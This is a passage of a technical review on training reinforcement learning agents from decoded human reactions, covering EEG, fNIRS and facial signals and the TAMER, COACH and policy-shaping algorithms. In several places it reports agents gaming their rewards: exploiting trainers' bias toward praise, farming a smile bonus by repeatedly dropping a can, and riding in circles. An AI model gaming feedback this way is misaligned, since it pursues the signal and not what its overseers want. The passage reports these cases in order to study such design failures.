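Another possible explanation was that the viewers may have been reacting on the man's behalf, since picking the right shell after a trick is a mistake from his own point of view. Albrecht and Bellebaum therefore had the shells move more than three times faster on half of the trials, which made his choices harder to predict without changing which ones were mistakes from anyone's point of view. The researchers had expected the peak between 250 and 420 milliseconds to vary with how surprising the choice was, but in 33 people it did not. Instead, an earlier peak, at about 160 milliseconds, was larger when viewers expected the choice less. This effect was small, and the researchers had not predicted it and noticed it only when they inspected the recordings. According to *Slip or fallacy?*, the same laboratory's study of pianists, expectation can fully explain the apparent effects of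 good and bad in these experiments. That is plausible, but it needs confirmation from other groups.

The paper on the fMRI experiment with human and non-human partners interprets the brain response to errors as a violated expectation, because a cue had told participants what the partner should do. But the partner was wrong half the time, so errors were not rare, and the same activity could simply mark the action as incorrect.

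The door experiment seems to point the other way, since winning mattered far more than surprise. But it only compared a prize with no prize, so it could not separate the effect of a good outcome from the effect of something arriving. *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error* describes an experiment that separated the two by including losses. The voltage was more negative when people escaped a loss than when they suffered one, even though escaping is better. So part of the large effect in the door experiment could come from the arrival of a prize rather than its value.

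Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, tested the same idea with money and painful electric shocks. An unexpected reward and an unexpected shock should move a signed signal in opposite directions and an unsigned signal in the same direction. As their title indicates, they favour the unsigned account.

The evidence suggests that brain responses to one's own wins and losses carry some information about valence, while responses to other people's actions depend heavily on expectation. A viewer who earns money when the robot succeeds falls between the two cases. Paying viewers, as Cui and colleagues did, may make their EEG carry more information about valence, but mainly about how they feel about the money.

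A surprise signal can still be useful when an agent is already competent, because most of the actions that surprise viewers are then probably mistakes, and an algorithm can learn from them. The signal is least reliable early in training, when viewers expect failure, and later if the agent becomes better than the viewers.

### Frontal alpha asymmetry

A different EEG measure promises to read valence directly. Alpha waves, which repeat 8 to 13 times a second, become weaker where the cortex is more active. Researchers compare their power over the left and right sides of the forehead:

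asymmetry = ln(right alpha power) − ln(left alpha power)

If the power is 12 units on the right and 10 on the left, the asymmetry is ln(1.2), or about +0.18, which suggests more activity on the left. For decades, many psychologists took activity on the left as a sign of approach motivation, the urge to move towards something, and activity on the right as a sign of withdrawal. Some researchers then treat approach as a stand-in for positive valence. This is risky because an angry person may also want to approach, so a viewer who wants to grab the robot and stop it would appear pleased.

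An early meta-analysis, *Depression, anxiety, and resting frontal EEG asymmetry*, found moderate links between resting asymmetry and both depression and anxiety. Later work has not supported the link with depression. The meta-analysis *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* found a negligible overall effect. *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders* looked for the link in five studies, using many defensible analyses, and found none.

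Supporters reply that asymmetry at rest is the wrong thing to measure. *Frontal alpha asymmetry during emotion regulation in adults with lifetime major depression* argues for recording it during emotional tasks, and cites work in which clips about disasters shifted healthy viewers' activity to the right. The argument also holds for agent training, since a person's temperament reveals little about whether she liked the robot's last move.

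But the largest test found no reliable link between frontal alpha asymmetry and approach motivation. In *Frontal Alpha Asymmetry as a Marker of Approach Motivation?*, Paul, Beauducel and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity from 740 people at rest, while they looked at pictures and while they played a guessing game. The researchers expected approach motivation to differ across the three situations, but the asymmetry did not reliably change between them, and it was unrelated to participants' self-reported personality traits. If the asymmetry doesn't respond reliably to emotional pictures in a sample this large, it is a poor candidate for scoring a robot's individual actions.

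### Signals available outside a scanner

The brain signals with the clearest link to valence are the hardest to record in everyday settings. The fMRI signatures use activity from across the whole brain, including the ventral striatum, which is too deep for the infrared light of an fNIRS headband to reach. The headband can record from the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex, but activity there also changes with effort and attention. A decoder trained on this activity therefore has a harder reverse-inference problem, because it has data from fewer regions to distinguish valence from effort and attention.

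EEG is portable, and the feedback-related response carries some information about valence, at least for a person's own winnings. But measuring the response requires knowing exactly when the outcome appeared, and a robot's slow reach for a can has no single moment when that happens. The response is also faint. In the door experiment, even after averaging many trials, the researchers could not find a clear peak in at least one condition for 66 of the 370 people they tested.

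The ErrP is the most practical of these signals, and researchers have trained several kinds of agent with it. It is better for flagging actions that may be wrong than for identifying good ones. An ErrP could be absent because the viewer approved of the action, expected the mistake or was not paying attention, so an algorithm that treats its absence as approval will sometimes reward mistakes.

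## Turning a noisy, delayed reading into feedback for an agent

A decoder outputs a number, such as h = +1 for a reaction that looks approving and −1 for one that looks disapproving. Before an agent can learn from this number, a programmer has to decide what it refers to, because each interpretation requires a different formula. A −1 could mean that the last action had bad consequences, that it was worse than the agent's usual behaviour, or that a different action would have been right.

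### Where a reaction can enter learning

In the rules below, s is the state, a is the action, and α and β set how much weight the reaction gets.

| Use of h | Rule | What the reaction stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | r′ = h | How good the last step was |
| Added reward | r′ = r + αh | A bonus or penalty on top of the task's own reward, r |
| Value correction | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βh | How well the action will turn out in the long run |
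| Advantage | θ ← θ + ηh∇log π(s, a) | Whether the action was better than the agent's usual choice |
| Label | P(a is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ) | A fallible vote on whether the action was right |
| Replay priority | P(i) = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + …) | How useful it would be to learn from experience i again |

Most of the early EEG experiments that Poole and Lee review used the decoded signal as the whole reward. This is simple, but it causes trouble if most reactions count as approval, because an RL agent adds up its rewards. Suppose a decoder gives +1 for every step without a sign of disapproval. Ignoring discounting, a robot would earn 10 points for finishing its job in 10 steps and 50 points for taking 50. People who give feedback on purpose also praise more than they criticise, and Poole and Lee describe agents that learned to exploit this bias.

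If the reaction is added to the task's own reward, the agent is still rewarded for the original goal, but it may also pursue reactions if α is large. A value correction can be added either to the learning target or only when the agent chooses an action. Many algorithms repeatedly move Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Adding βh to that target has the same effect as adding it to the reward. If the algorithm adds βh only when the agent chooses an action, the stored Q-values still describe the task's own reward, and setting β to zero immediately removes the reaction's direct influence.

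Setting replay priority requires the least information about a reaction. Many agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If an experience that provoked a strong reaction has a priority of 3 and an ordinary one has a priority of 1, the agent will revisit the first one three times as often. The reaction needs no positive or negative sign, so a measure of arousal or surprise would be enough. The closest method in Poole and Lee's review filters experiences instead of ranking them. It keeps a second buffer for EEG feedback with high model confidence, and trains the agent on samples from both buffers.

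### TAMER

TAMER trains an agent to predict a person's feedback and then choose the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone (2009) designed it for key presses in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, but a decoded reaction can replace them. The agent ignores the task's own reward and uses a discount factor of zero, so it considers only the feedback for its next action. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who judges an action has already thought about its consequences.

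At each time step, the agent goes through the following loop:

1. It collects any feedback, h, that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes an error by subtracting the feedback it had predicted.
3. It adjusts its prediction model in proportion to that error.
4. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for every available action.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

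Suppose the model predicts +0.2 for putting a bottle in the can bin, and the viewer's reaction is −1. The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the prediction falls to 0.08. After a few more frowns, it will be lower than the prediction for some other action, which the agent will then try.

The agent skips the update when h is zero because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. A lack of feedback is easy to detect with a keyboard, but a camera-based decoder can produce a score for every frame, so its designers have to choose which scores count as no reaction.

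Nine people used feedback to train TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison had learned little or nothing by then, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Tetris agents acted less than once a second, so trainers could respond to each move. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore spreads credit for the feedback over recent steps. The credit for a step is the probability that the person was responding to it:

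credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time the step occupied

Here x is the number of seconds before the feedback arrived, and f(x) describes how likely a delay of that length is. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely, so f(x) = 1/0.4 = 2.5 in that range and zero elsewhere. Suppose a key press arrives just as a step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit. The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago, of which 0.10 seconds fall in the range, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each, for a total of 1.

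The choice of f can determine whether the agent learns. Poole and Lee report that in a later version of TAMER that played Atari Bowling, a flat curve from 0.28 to 4 seconds worked well, while a curve that peaked at 0.28 seconds did much worse. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied TAMER's credit assignment to feedback from recordings of people's voices.

### COACH

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, a detour that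 avoided the green squares.

People rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 among those whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. The last two groups did not differ reliably from each other. People seem to have praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

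Feedback of this kind resembles an advantage more than a reward. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent almost always chooses the first, its average return is about 1, so the second action has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1. Once the agent learns to choose the third, the second action's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1. The third action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer can stop praising it without harm.

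COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + ηh∇log π(s, a)

The policy's adjustable parameters are θ, the size of each update is η, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient, ∇log π(s, a), makes that action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

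One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest. In one test, the trainer gave the TAMER robot many rewards in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, and later gave it a single reward for the same thing. The single reward was smaller than the robot had predicted, so its prediction fell and it drove off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, this comparison involved only one trainer, who knew how both algorithms worked.

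COACH treats feedback as an advantage, which measures an action against the agent's actual policy. Viewers can only guess at that policy from what they have seen, so their signed prediction errors may suit COACH less well than they appear to.

### Policy shaping

Policy shaping treats each reaction as evidence about which action is right. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, presented an algorithm called Advise that counts "right" and "wrong" labels for each action. If C is the probability that a label is correct and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is right is:

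P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7 and a lead of two "right" labels, P = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips and P stays at 50% however many arrive.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from the task's reward. Suppose the agent's own experience gives action A a probability of 40% and action B 60%, while the labels give A 84% and B 16%. The products are 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.336 for A and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for B, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.096), or about 78% of the time.

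Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated feedback in tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. With perfect labels in Frogger, its improvement over an agent without feedback was about four times that from adding the labels to the reward. When labels were correct only 55% of the time, Pac-Man agents using Advise did about as well as those without feedback, while those that received the labels as added reward did worse on average. The comparison favoured Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C and left the other methods with settings tuned for perfect feedback. With a real viewer, someone would have to estimate C, which could change during a session.

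Poole and Lee use "policy shaping" more broadly, for any method that changes how the agent chooses actions. One such method, control sharing, lets a policy learned from the person determine some fraction of the agent's actions.

### Late reactions

The difficulty of credit assignment depends on the sensor and on how fast the agent acts. The table compares typical lags with two of the time steps above, 150 milliseconds in Mountain Car and 33 milliseconds for the wheeled robot. The range of lags for facial expressions comes from Cui and colleagues' driving game.

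| Signal | Lag after the event | In steps of 150 ms | In steps of 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 1 to 5 | 6 to 24 |
| ErrP peaks | 0.08 to 0.5 s | up to 3 | 2 to 15 |
| Facial reaction | from 2.8 s before to 3.6 s after | from 19 before to 24 after | from 85 before to 109 after |
| fNIRS response | 5 to 7 s | 33 to 47 | 152 to 212 |

The algorithm can easily correct a long lag if it is constant, by shifting the recording back by that amount. A lag that varies is a bigger problem. ErrPs have fairly steady timing, so Poole and Lee expect them to make credit assignment easier, at least when the error is obvious at a glance.

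Suppose a robot arm takes one action every two seconds and its viewer wears an fNIRS headband. At 0 seconds the arm drops a bottle into the bin for cans. It then moves back, grips a can and, at 6 seconds, begins to place the can correctly. The decoder detects the viewer's disapproval of the bottle drop at 6.5 seconds. An algorithm that attributes the disapproval to the current action will train the arm to stop putting cans in the bin.

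TAMER's method does better if the programmer assumes that the lag is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 7 seconds. The action that began at 0 seconds took place 4.5 to 6.5 seconds before the report, so it covers 1.5 seconds of that 2-second range and gets 75% of the blame. The action before it wrongly gets the other 25%, but this should average out if different actions precede the error on different occasions. If the arm always does the same thing before dropping a bottle, that action will keep getting part of the blame.

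The wheeled robot's version of COACH applied feedback to the action six steps, or 0.2 seconds, earlier and gave less credit to the actions before it. For ordinary feedback, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also reward a long sequence of actions by pressing a button worth +4, whose credit took almost four minutes to halve. A smile doesn't show which kind of feedback is meant, so an algorithm would have to guess whether it refers to the last move or the whole performance.

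Facial expressions pose another problem because people can react to an event before it happens. A passenger may grimace two seconds before a crash because she sees it coming. TAMER applies feedback only to earlier actions, so it would penalize whatever the car did before the grimace. That is correct if the car had already taken the corner too fast, but wrong if braking after the grimace could still have prevented the crash. Poole and Lee consider it an open question how an agent should use reactions to events that haven't happened yet.

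### Random errors and systematic errors

Decoders make many mistakes, but random ones do surprisingly little harm. Suppose a viewer's true judgement of each action is +1 or −1, and the decoder reverses it with probability e, regardless of the action. The average reading for an action she approves of is:

(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

For an action she disapproves of, the average is −(1 − 2e). With e = 0.3, the averages are +0.4 for actions she approves of and −0.4 for those she doesn't. The signal shrinks to 40% of its original size, but good actions still score above bad ones on average as long as e is below 0.5. If h is the whole reward, shrinking every reward by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. If h is added to another reward, the agent behaves as though α were smaller.

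Noise slows learning. Under Griffith and colleagues' formula, an agent whose labels are 70% correct needs 3 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones for an action to have about a 93% chance of being right. Getting that lead takes about 8 labels on average. If the labels are 55% correct, the agent needs a lead of 13, which takes about 130 labels. This helps explain how agents can learn from weak EEG decoders in small environments, where the same situations come up repeatedly.

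An agent that tolerates a lot of noise may be making little use of the signal. This seemed to be true of the simulated robot in the 2026 fNIRS study when the reaction was part of its reward.

Errors that depend on the action are much more harmful. Suppose an ErrP decoder partly detects surprise. It flags a surprising but good move as an error 60% of the time, and a dull but bad move, which the viewer expected, only 40% of the time. If a flag counts as −1 and no flag as +1, the average readings are:

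- surprising good move: 0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2
- dull bad move: 0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

The agent will learn to prefer the bad move, and more data will make it more confident in that preference. The decoder's overall accuracy may not reveal this. If such moves make up 10% of all actions, and the decoder is 40% accurate on them and 80% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 76%.

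Griffith and colleagues simulated labels that were wrong at random, so their results are of little help with this problem. Algorithms that assume random mistakes have the same limitation, and these might include Poole and Lee's example of an EEG reward function designed to withstand wrong labels. A programmer who knew the error rate for each kind of action could correct for the errors, but measuring those rates requires asking viewers what they think of surprising good moves and dull bad ones.

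### Rare mistakes

As with scowls, most of a decoder's flags can be false alarms when bad actions are rare. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad, and the decoder flags 75% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, only 75 of its 255 flags, or 29%, are right.

This gets worse as the agent improves. At the start of training, when perhaps 500 actions in 1,000 are bad, 79% of the flags are right. Once the agent makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, the decoder flags about 7 or 8 of them along with 198 good actions, so fewer than 4% of the flags are right. Rare errors may produce clearer ErrPs than frequent ones, but even if the decoder caught all 10, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. To keep 29% of its flags right while still catching 7 or 8 of the mistakes, the decoder would have to cut its false alarms from 20% of good actions to about 2%.

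The agent can still learn the right thing when the percentage is low. With these rates, and a flag again counting as −1, a good action has an average reading of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and a bad one 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, however rare bad actions are. An agent that averages many readings of the same action will therefore rank it correctly, as long as the decoder is equally likely to flag any good action. False alarms matter more for a robot that stops or changes course at every flag, and in large environments, where the agent may never meet the same situation twice.

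Several algorithms in Poole and Lee's review give human feedback less weight as training goes on. This limits the damage from false alarms late in training, but it also makes the agent less responsive if a viewer notices a new problem after the agent has become competent. Another method collects feedback only when the agent is unsure of its action, so a larger share of the actions the viewer judges should be bad.

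### Potential-based shaping

Adding a reaction to the task's reward can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses one point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a programmer adds three points for each move towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point each time it goes forward and back. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that their simulated bicycle had actually ridden in circles because they rewarded it for approaching the goal without penalising it for moving away.

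Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999. They assign each state a potential, Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. The agent's bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, a forward move raises the potential by three and a backward move lowers it by three. There is no discounting, so the bonuses cancel out over a loop and the bicycle loses two points per loop, as it would without them.

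The same cancellation happens on any route. In the discounted sum of bonuses, the potential the agent gains on entering each state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the sum is −Φ for the starting state. Every action's Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions and the best policy do not change. Learning can become much faster with a good potential or slower with a bad one.

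A raw decoded reaction has no such guarantee. Suppose a viewer smiles every time a robot picks up a can and doesn't react when it puts one down. With r′ = r + αh, the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping and retrieving the same can, because the formula subtracts nothing when the robot leaves the state that made her smile. Griffith and colleagues also point out that feedback can break the potential-based condition when it is inconsistent with the best policy.

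A programmer could instead use past reactions to train a model that estimates how promising each state looks to viewers, then use the frozen model as Φ. The guarantee would hold even if the decoder were always wrong, but it would also prevent viewers from changing the agent's goal. If the task's reward doesn't account for swinging a knife near people, a fully trained robot will still do it whenever that earns more reward, even if viewers wince. Potential-based shaping is therefore suitable when reactions are meant to speed up learning, but not when they are meant to supply preferences that the reward leaves out.

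### When the same behaviour stops earning a reaction

People react less to things they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. A viewer may laugh the first time a robot does a somersault and barely smile the tenth time, even if she still wants somersaults. Suppose her reaction starts at +1 and shrinks by a fifth with each repetition, while a dull wave of the arm always gets +0.3. By the seventh somersault her reaction is down to +0.26, so an agent that compared only the latest reactions would switch to waving. If her reaction recovered after a break, the agent might alternate between the two without learning that she preferred the somersault.

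Changing expectations can also weaken a reaction, but they change the person's judgement too, whereas habituation changes only the reaction. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they designed TAMER to keep updating its predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues later found evidence that expectations affect feedback when they had people train virtual dogs. Tiredness and boredom can also flatten a viewer's face. An algorithm that receives only the weaker reaction cannot distinguish between these causes.

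How much harm fading reactions do depends on the formula. If reactions fade to exactly zero, both TAMER and COACH stop updating and the agent keeps what it has learned. If they fade to small positive values, COACH keeps strengthening the behaviour, while TAMER lowers its prediction and the agent may abandon the behaviour. When h is the reward, a fading reaction makes the behaviour look steadily worse. Subtracting the viewer's recent average helps to remove the effect of her mood, but it makes this problem worse, because lasting approval becomes part of the average and disappears from the signal.

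Even people who give feedback on purpose often give plenty early in training and very little later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that several TAMER studies found this pattern. They also describe an experiment in which Knox and his colleagues made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback in response, but the agent's performance suffered.

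## Agents trained on facial reactions

People who train an agent with buttons soon press them less often, but a camera can record their faces for as long as they watch. In most of the early experiments, people made expressions on purpose, so the software didn't have to detect whether a smile was a reaction to the agent. Training an agent on the expressions of viewers who don't know they are teaching it is harder, and there is less evidence that it works.

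### Expressions made on purpose

In *Affect and Learning* (Broekens, 2007), an observer helped a simulated robot find food in a maze. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the food and nothing for walking along the paths. A webcam tracked nine blue stickers on the observer's face, and software compared their positions with examples of the same person looking neutral, happy and afraid. A smile added to the robot's reward and a frightened look subtracted the same amount, which was 0.5 in one version of the experiment and 2 in the others.

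While the observer was responding, the robot needed fewer steps to reach the food than robots that learned alone. This advantage gradually disappeared once the observer stopped. In another version, the robot also trained a network to predict the observer's feedback from its surroundings. It kept its advantage by using those predictions after the observer stopped.

Broekens reported that two hours of smiling at a screen led to "burning eyes and painful facial muscles", so the observer responded only when the robot was in one square of the maze, where the simulation slowed to one action per second. This makes the result less impressive, because a bonus partway along the route would probably speed up learning whether it came from a smile or a button. Broekens made much the same point, but argued that smiling at a mobile robot would be more natural than carrying buttons around.

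Broekens set the value of each expression in advance, whereas the agent in *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) learned these values from experience. The agent had to choose a grip that suited an object, then move towards the object over several steps, as a prosthetic hand might. If the grip was wrong, the user pressed a button, which gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to choose again. The agent received no other rewards.

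The agent observed only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It learned a Q-value for each action given the user's expression. For example, if moving forward while the user looked sad usually led to one button press, its Q-value would fall to about −5, while the Q-value of moving forward while the user smiled would stay near 0. The agent learned to switch between grips until the user's expression indicated that it should move forward.

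In the main test, one well-trained user helped the agent grasp 15 objects it had not seen before. The researchers had asked the user to be as expressive as possible. The user pressed the button 137 times on average, compared with 624 times for an agent that received the identity of the object and the grip instead of the user's face. The user did not know which agent was running, although an agent that waits for a smile may be easy to recognise.

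The comparison favoured the face-reading agent, because the other agent identified each object by an arbitrary code and could not apply what it learned about one object to another. With only two grips, the agent trained with buttons alone did better. The face-reading agent had no information about the object, so it never learned which grip suited which object, and its user would have to keep approving grips for as long as she used the hand.

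Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, designed an agent that could eventually manage without its trainer. It makes two separate predictions for each action: Q, the long-term reward from the task, and H, the feedback a person would give. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

score = α_q Q + α_h H

Both weights start at 1, but α_h, the weight on the person's feedback, shrinks by 0.01% at every step. The person's feedback therefore guides the agent's early exploration, and the task's own reward determines its final behavior.

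The researchers tested this in a maze and a taxi game, with a program giving feedback in place of a person. It praised moves that brought the agent closer to its goal and criticised the others. The feedback could arrive up to two steps late or not at all, and in some tests it stopped after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER outperformed agents that learned only from the task's reward or only from feedback. Simply adding the feedback to the task's reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but the benefit largely disappeared when it was late.

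Arakawa and colleagues used real faces only in a demonstration with a small robot car in a maze. A network classified the observer's expressions. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned its way through the maze. This is not surprising, because random errors at this rate would weaken the average signal by only 30%. The car was not compared with one that learned without facial feedback, so the demonstration is not evidence that the observer's expressions sped up learning.

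### Teaching Mario in a museum

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. They asked 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The agent used TAMER, a method in which an agent learns to predict a person's feedback. Visitors took part in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and sat facing away from each other. For up to 15 minutes, they pressed one key to reward Mario and another to punish him while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers analysed data from 498 visitors. They excluded the other 63, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, given feedback at random or interrupted their relatives.

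The researchers randomly assigned visitors to four conditions. In the control condition, visitors used the keys. In the second, the researchers told visitors that their happy and sad expressions would train Mario too. In the third, visitors saw a leaderboard comparing their Mario's score with others in their group. The fourth combined the leaderboard with the instruction about faces. In all four conditions, only the key presses actually trained Mario, because the researchers could not read faces accurately enough in real time.

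Visitors moved their mouths more when they thought their facial expressions counted as feedback. Competition increased movement across almost the whole face. Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict which key a visitor had pressed from video of the second before the key press and the second after. They used about 207,000 key presses and tested the network on people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

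| Condition | Visitors analysed | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Instruction to use faces | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Both | 154 | 78% |

Telling visitors to use their faces raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, and competing on a leaderboard raised it by seven or eight. The leaderboard didn't require anyone to make facial expressions, so people who care how an agent does may be easier to read even when they aren't trying to communicate.

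A strength of the study is that visitors supplied the labels themselves. Each key press recorded what a person thought of Mario's behaviour at that moment, whereas in many other studies this has to be inferred from the agent's score. But the key presses also made the network's task easier, because they identified exactly which moments to analyse. An agent with only a camera would have to distinguish reactions to its behaviour from other smiles and frowns.

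To find out whether Mario could have learned from faces, the researchers replayed each training session and replaced every key press with the network's guess. They saved the resulting policy every 200 steps and tested it on 20 games. In the first three conditions, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the condition with both competition and instructions, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the visitors' actual key presses.

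Neither score is good, since finishing a level was worth 100 points. One of the researchers had previously used the keys to train an agent that scored about 120. The visitors' agents also got worse partway through training. According to Li and colleagues, visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, then tried to teach him more complicated things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points, so some of the fall in the score may have happened because Mario was learning what visitors wanted.

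The network's 73% accuracy helped the agent surprisingly little. If the errors had been random, the average signal would have kept 46% of its strength, which should be enough for an agent that sees the same situations often. The network may have made more mistakes in some situations than in others, or 2,800 steps may have been too few for errors to average out in such a varied game.

The replay also left out an important part of live training, because visitors never reacted to the face-trained agent's own behavior. Mario's movements in each recording came from the agent that had learned from key presses. If the face-trained agent had started jumping into pits, visitors might have corrected it by looking horrified, or encouraged it by laughing.

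### Viewers who did not know they were teaching

Cui and colleagues believed they were the first to try learning from people who had not been told to teach or react. Their 17 observers, mostly computer science students, watched an automated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car.

The experiment gave observers several reasons to care about the taxi. Each observer first drove it to learn the rules, then received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per round to hire a taxi for three rounds. They chose which taxi to hire, but the taxis differed only in appearance. After each round, the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's earnings. At the end, the observers exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card.

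The researchers made the taxi drive erratically so that people would have plenty of good and bad events to react to. A competent taxi would have drawn far fewer negative reactions to learn from. After each event, the taxi chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes switched targets on the way.

Because the taxi's rewards matched the observers' winnings and losses, the researchers could use the rewards to label the videos. They processed each video in four steps:

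1. A program called OpenFace measured the movements of facial muscles and the position of the head in each of 30 frames per second.
2. The researchers subtracted a running average from the head's position, so that it mattered less where a person was sitting. They then measured how quickly the head moved back and forth, which helps to detect nods and shakes.
3. They combined neighbouring frames into blocks and kept the highest value of each measurement, so that brief expressions would not disappear.
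4. A neural network used a series of these blocks to estimate the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

Observers sometimes reacted before an event, so the researchers tried some time windows that began before it. The best window started at the event and included the next 12 blocks. Early facial reactions may still contain useful warnings, but including them did not improve this network.

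During training, the network adjusted its parameters to reduce the following loss:

loss = −ln P(correct reward) − 2 ln P(correct sign) + gesture error

The second term treats the two penalties as one class, so it adds to the loss when the network mistakes something bad for something good. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network gives a 30% probability to the correct reward of −1. If it gives 60% to −5 and 10% to +6, the first two terms add up to −ln 0.3 − 2 ln 0.9 = 1.41. If it instead gives 20% to −5 and 50% to +6, they add up to −ln 0.3 − 2 ln 0.5 = 2.59.

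The gesture error measures how well the network recognises smiles, frowns, nods and other gestures that two of the researchers marked in the videos. This extra task improved the results, but the network still did better than chance without it.

The researchers also tried to predict other quantities from the observers' faces, including each action's Q-value, its advantage and how surprising it was. None of the predictions did better than always guessing the average. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because an observer's face hardly changes from one time step to the next, while the correct answer can change a lot. The network could not predict advantages from these faces even though people's deliberate feedback often resembles an advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with their virtual dogs.

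### Working out what the viewer wants

One frown is weak evidence, so the taxi has to combine many reactions. It starts with the values of the three kinds of object (+6, −1 and −5), but no information about which kind has which value. It initially assigns equal probability to each of the six possible matches.

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, and the network estimates from the observer's face a 60% chance that this was worth −5, a 25% chance that it was worth −1 and a 15% chance that it was worth +6. Parked cars are worth −5 in two of the six possibilities, so the taxi gives each of those a probability of 30%. The two in which cars are worth −1 get 12.5% each, and the two in which they are worth +6 get 7.5% each. The taxi repeats this calculation after every event and drives according to the most likely possibility.

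To see whether faces contained enough information for this, the six researchers tried it themselves. They watched each observer's face alongside a version of the game that used colours to hide what the objects were, and then ranked the three objects. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs are in the right and wrong order:

τ = (correct pairs − incorrect pairs) / all pairs

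A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The researchers averaged 0.209, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Only one of the six did clearly better than chance, with an average of 0.569, or about 78% of pairs. At least some faces therefore contain useful information, but most of the researchers struggled to find it.

The network also beat chance on rounds held out from training, one from each observer (p = 0.0024). It had trained on other rounds from the same people, so the test included no new faces. The network generally did badly with observers whom the researchers also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces show very little reaction.

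Another weakness was that observers' gestures looked similar after losses of $1 and $5. The researchers also tested how well the method could recover from false starting beliefs, and the hardest to correct was a 90% belief in the ranking that swapped the two penalties. Confusing the penalties matters little when the taxi can drive to a passenger and avoid both obstacles, but it would matter much more for a car that had to hit one or the other.

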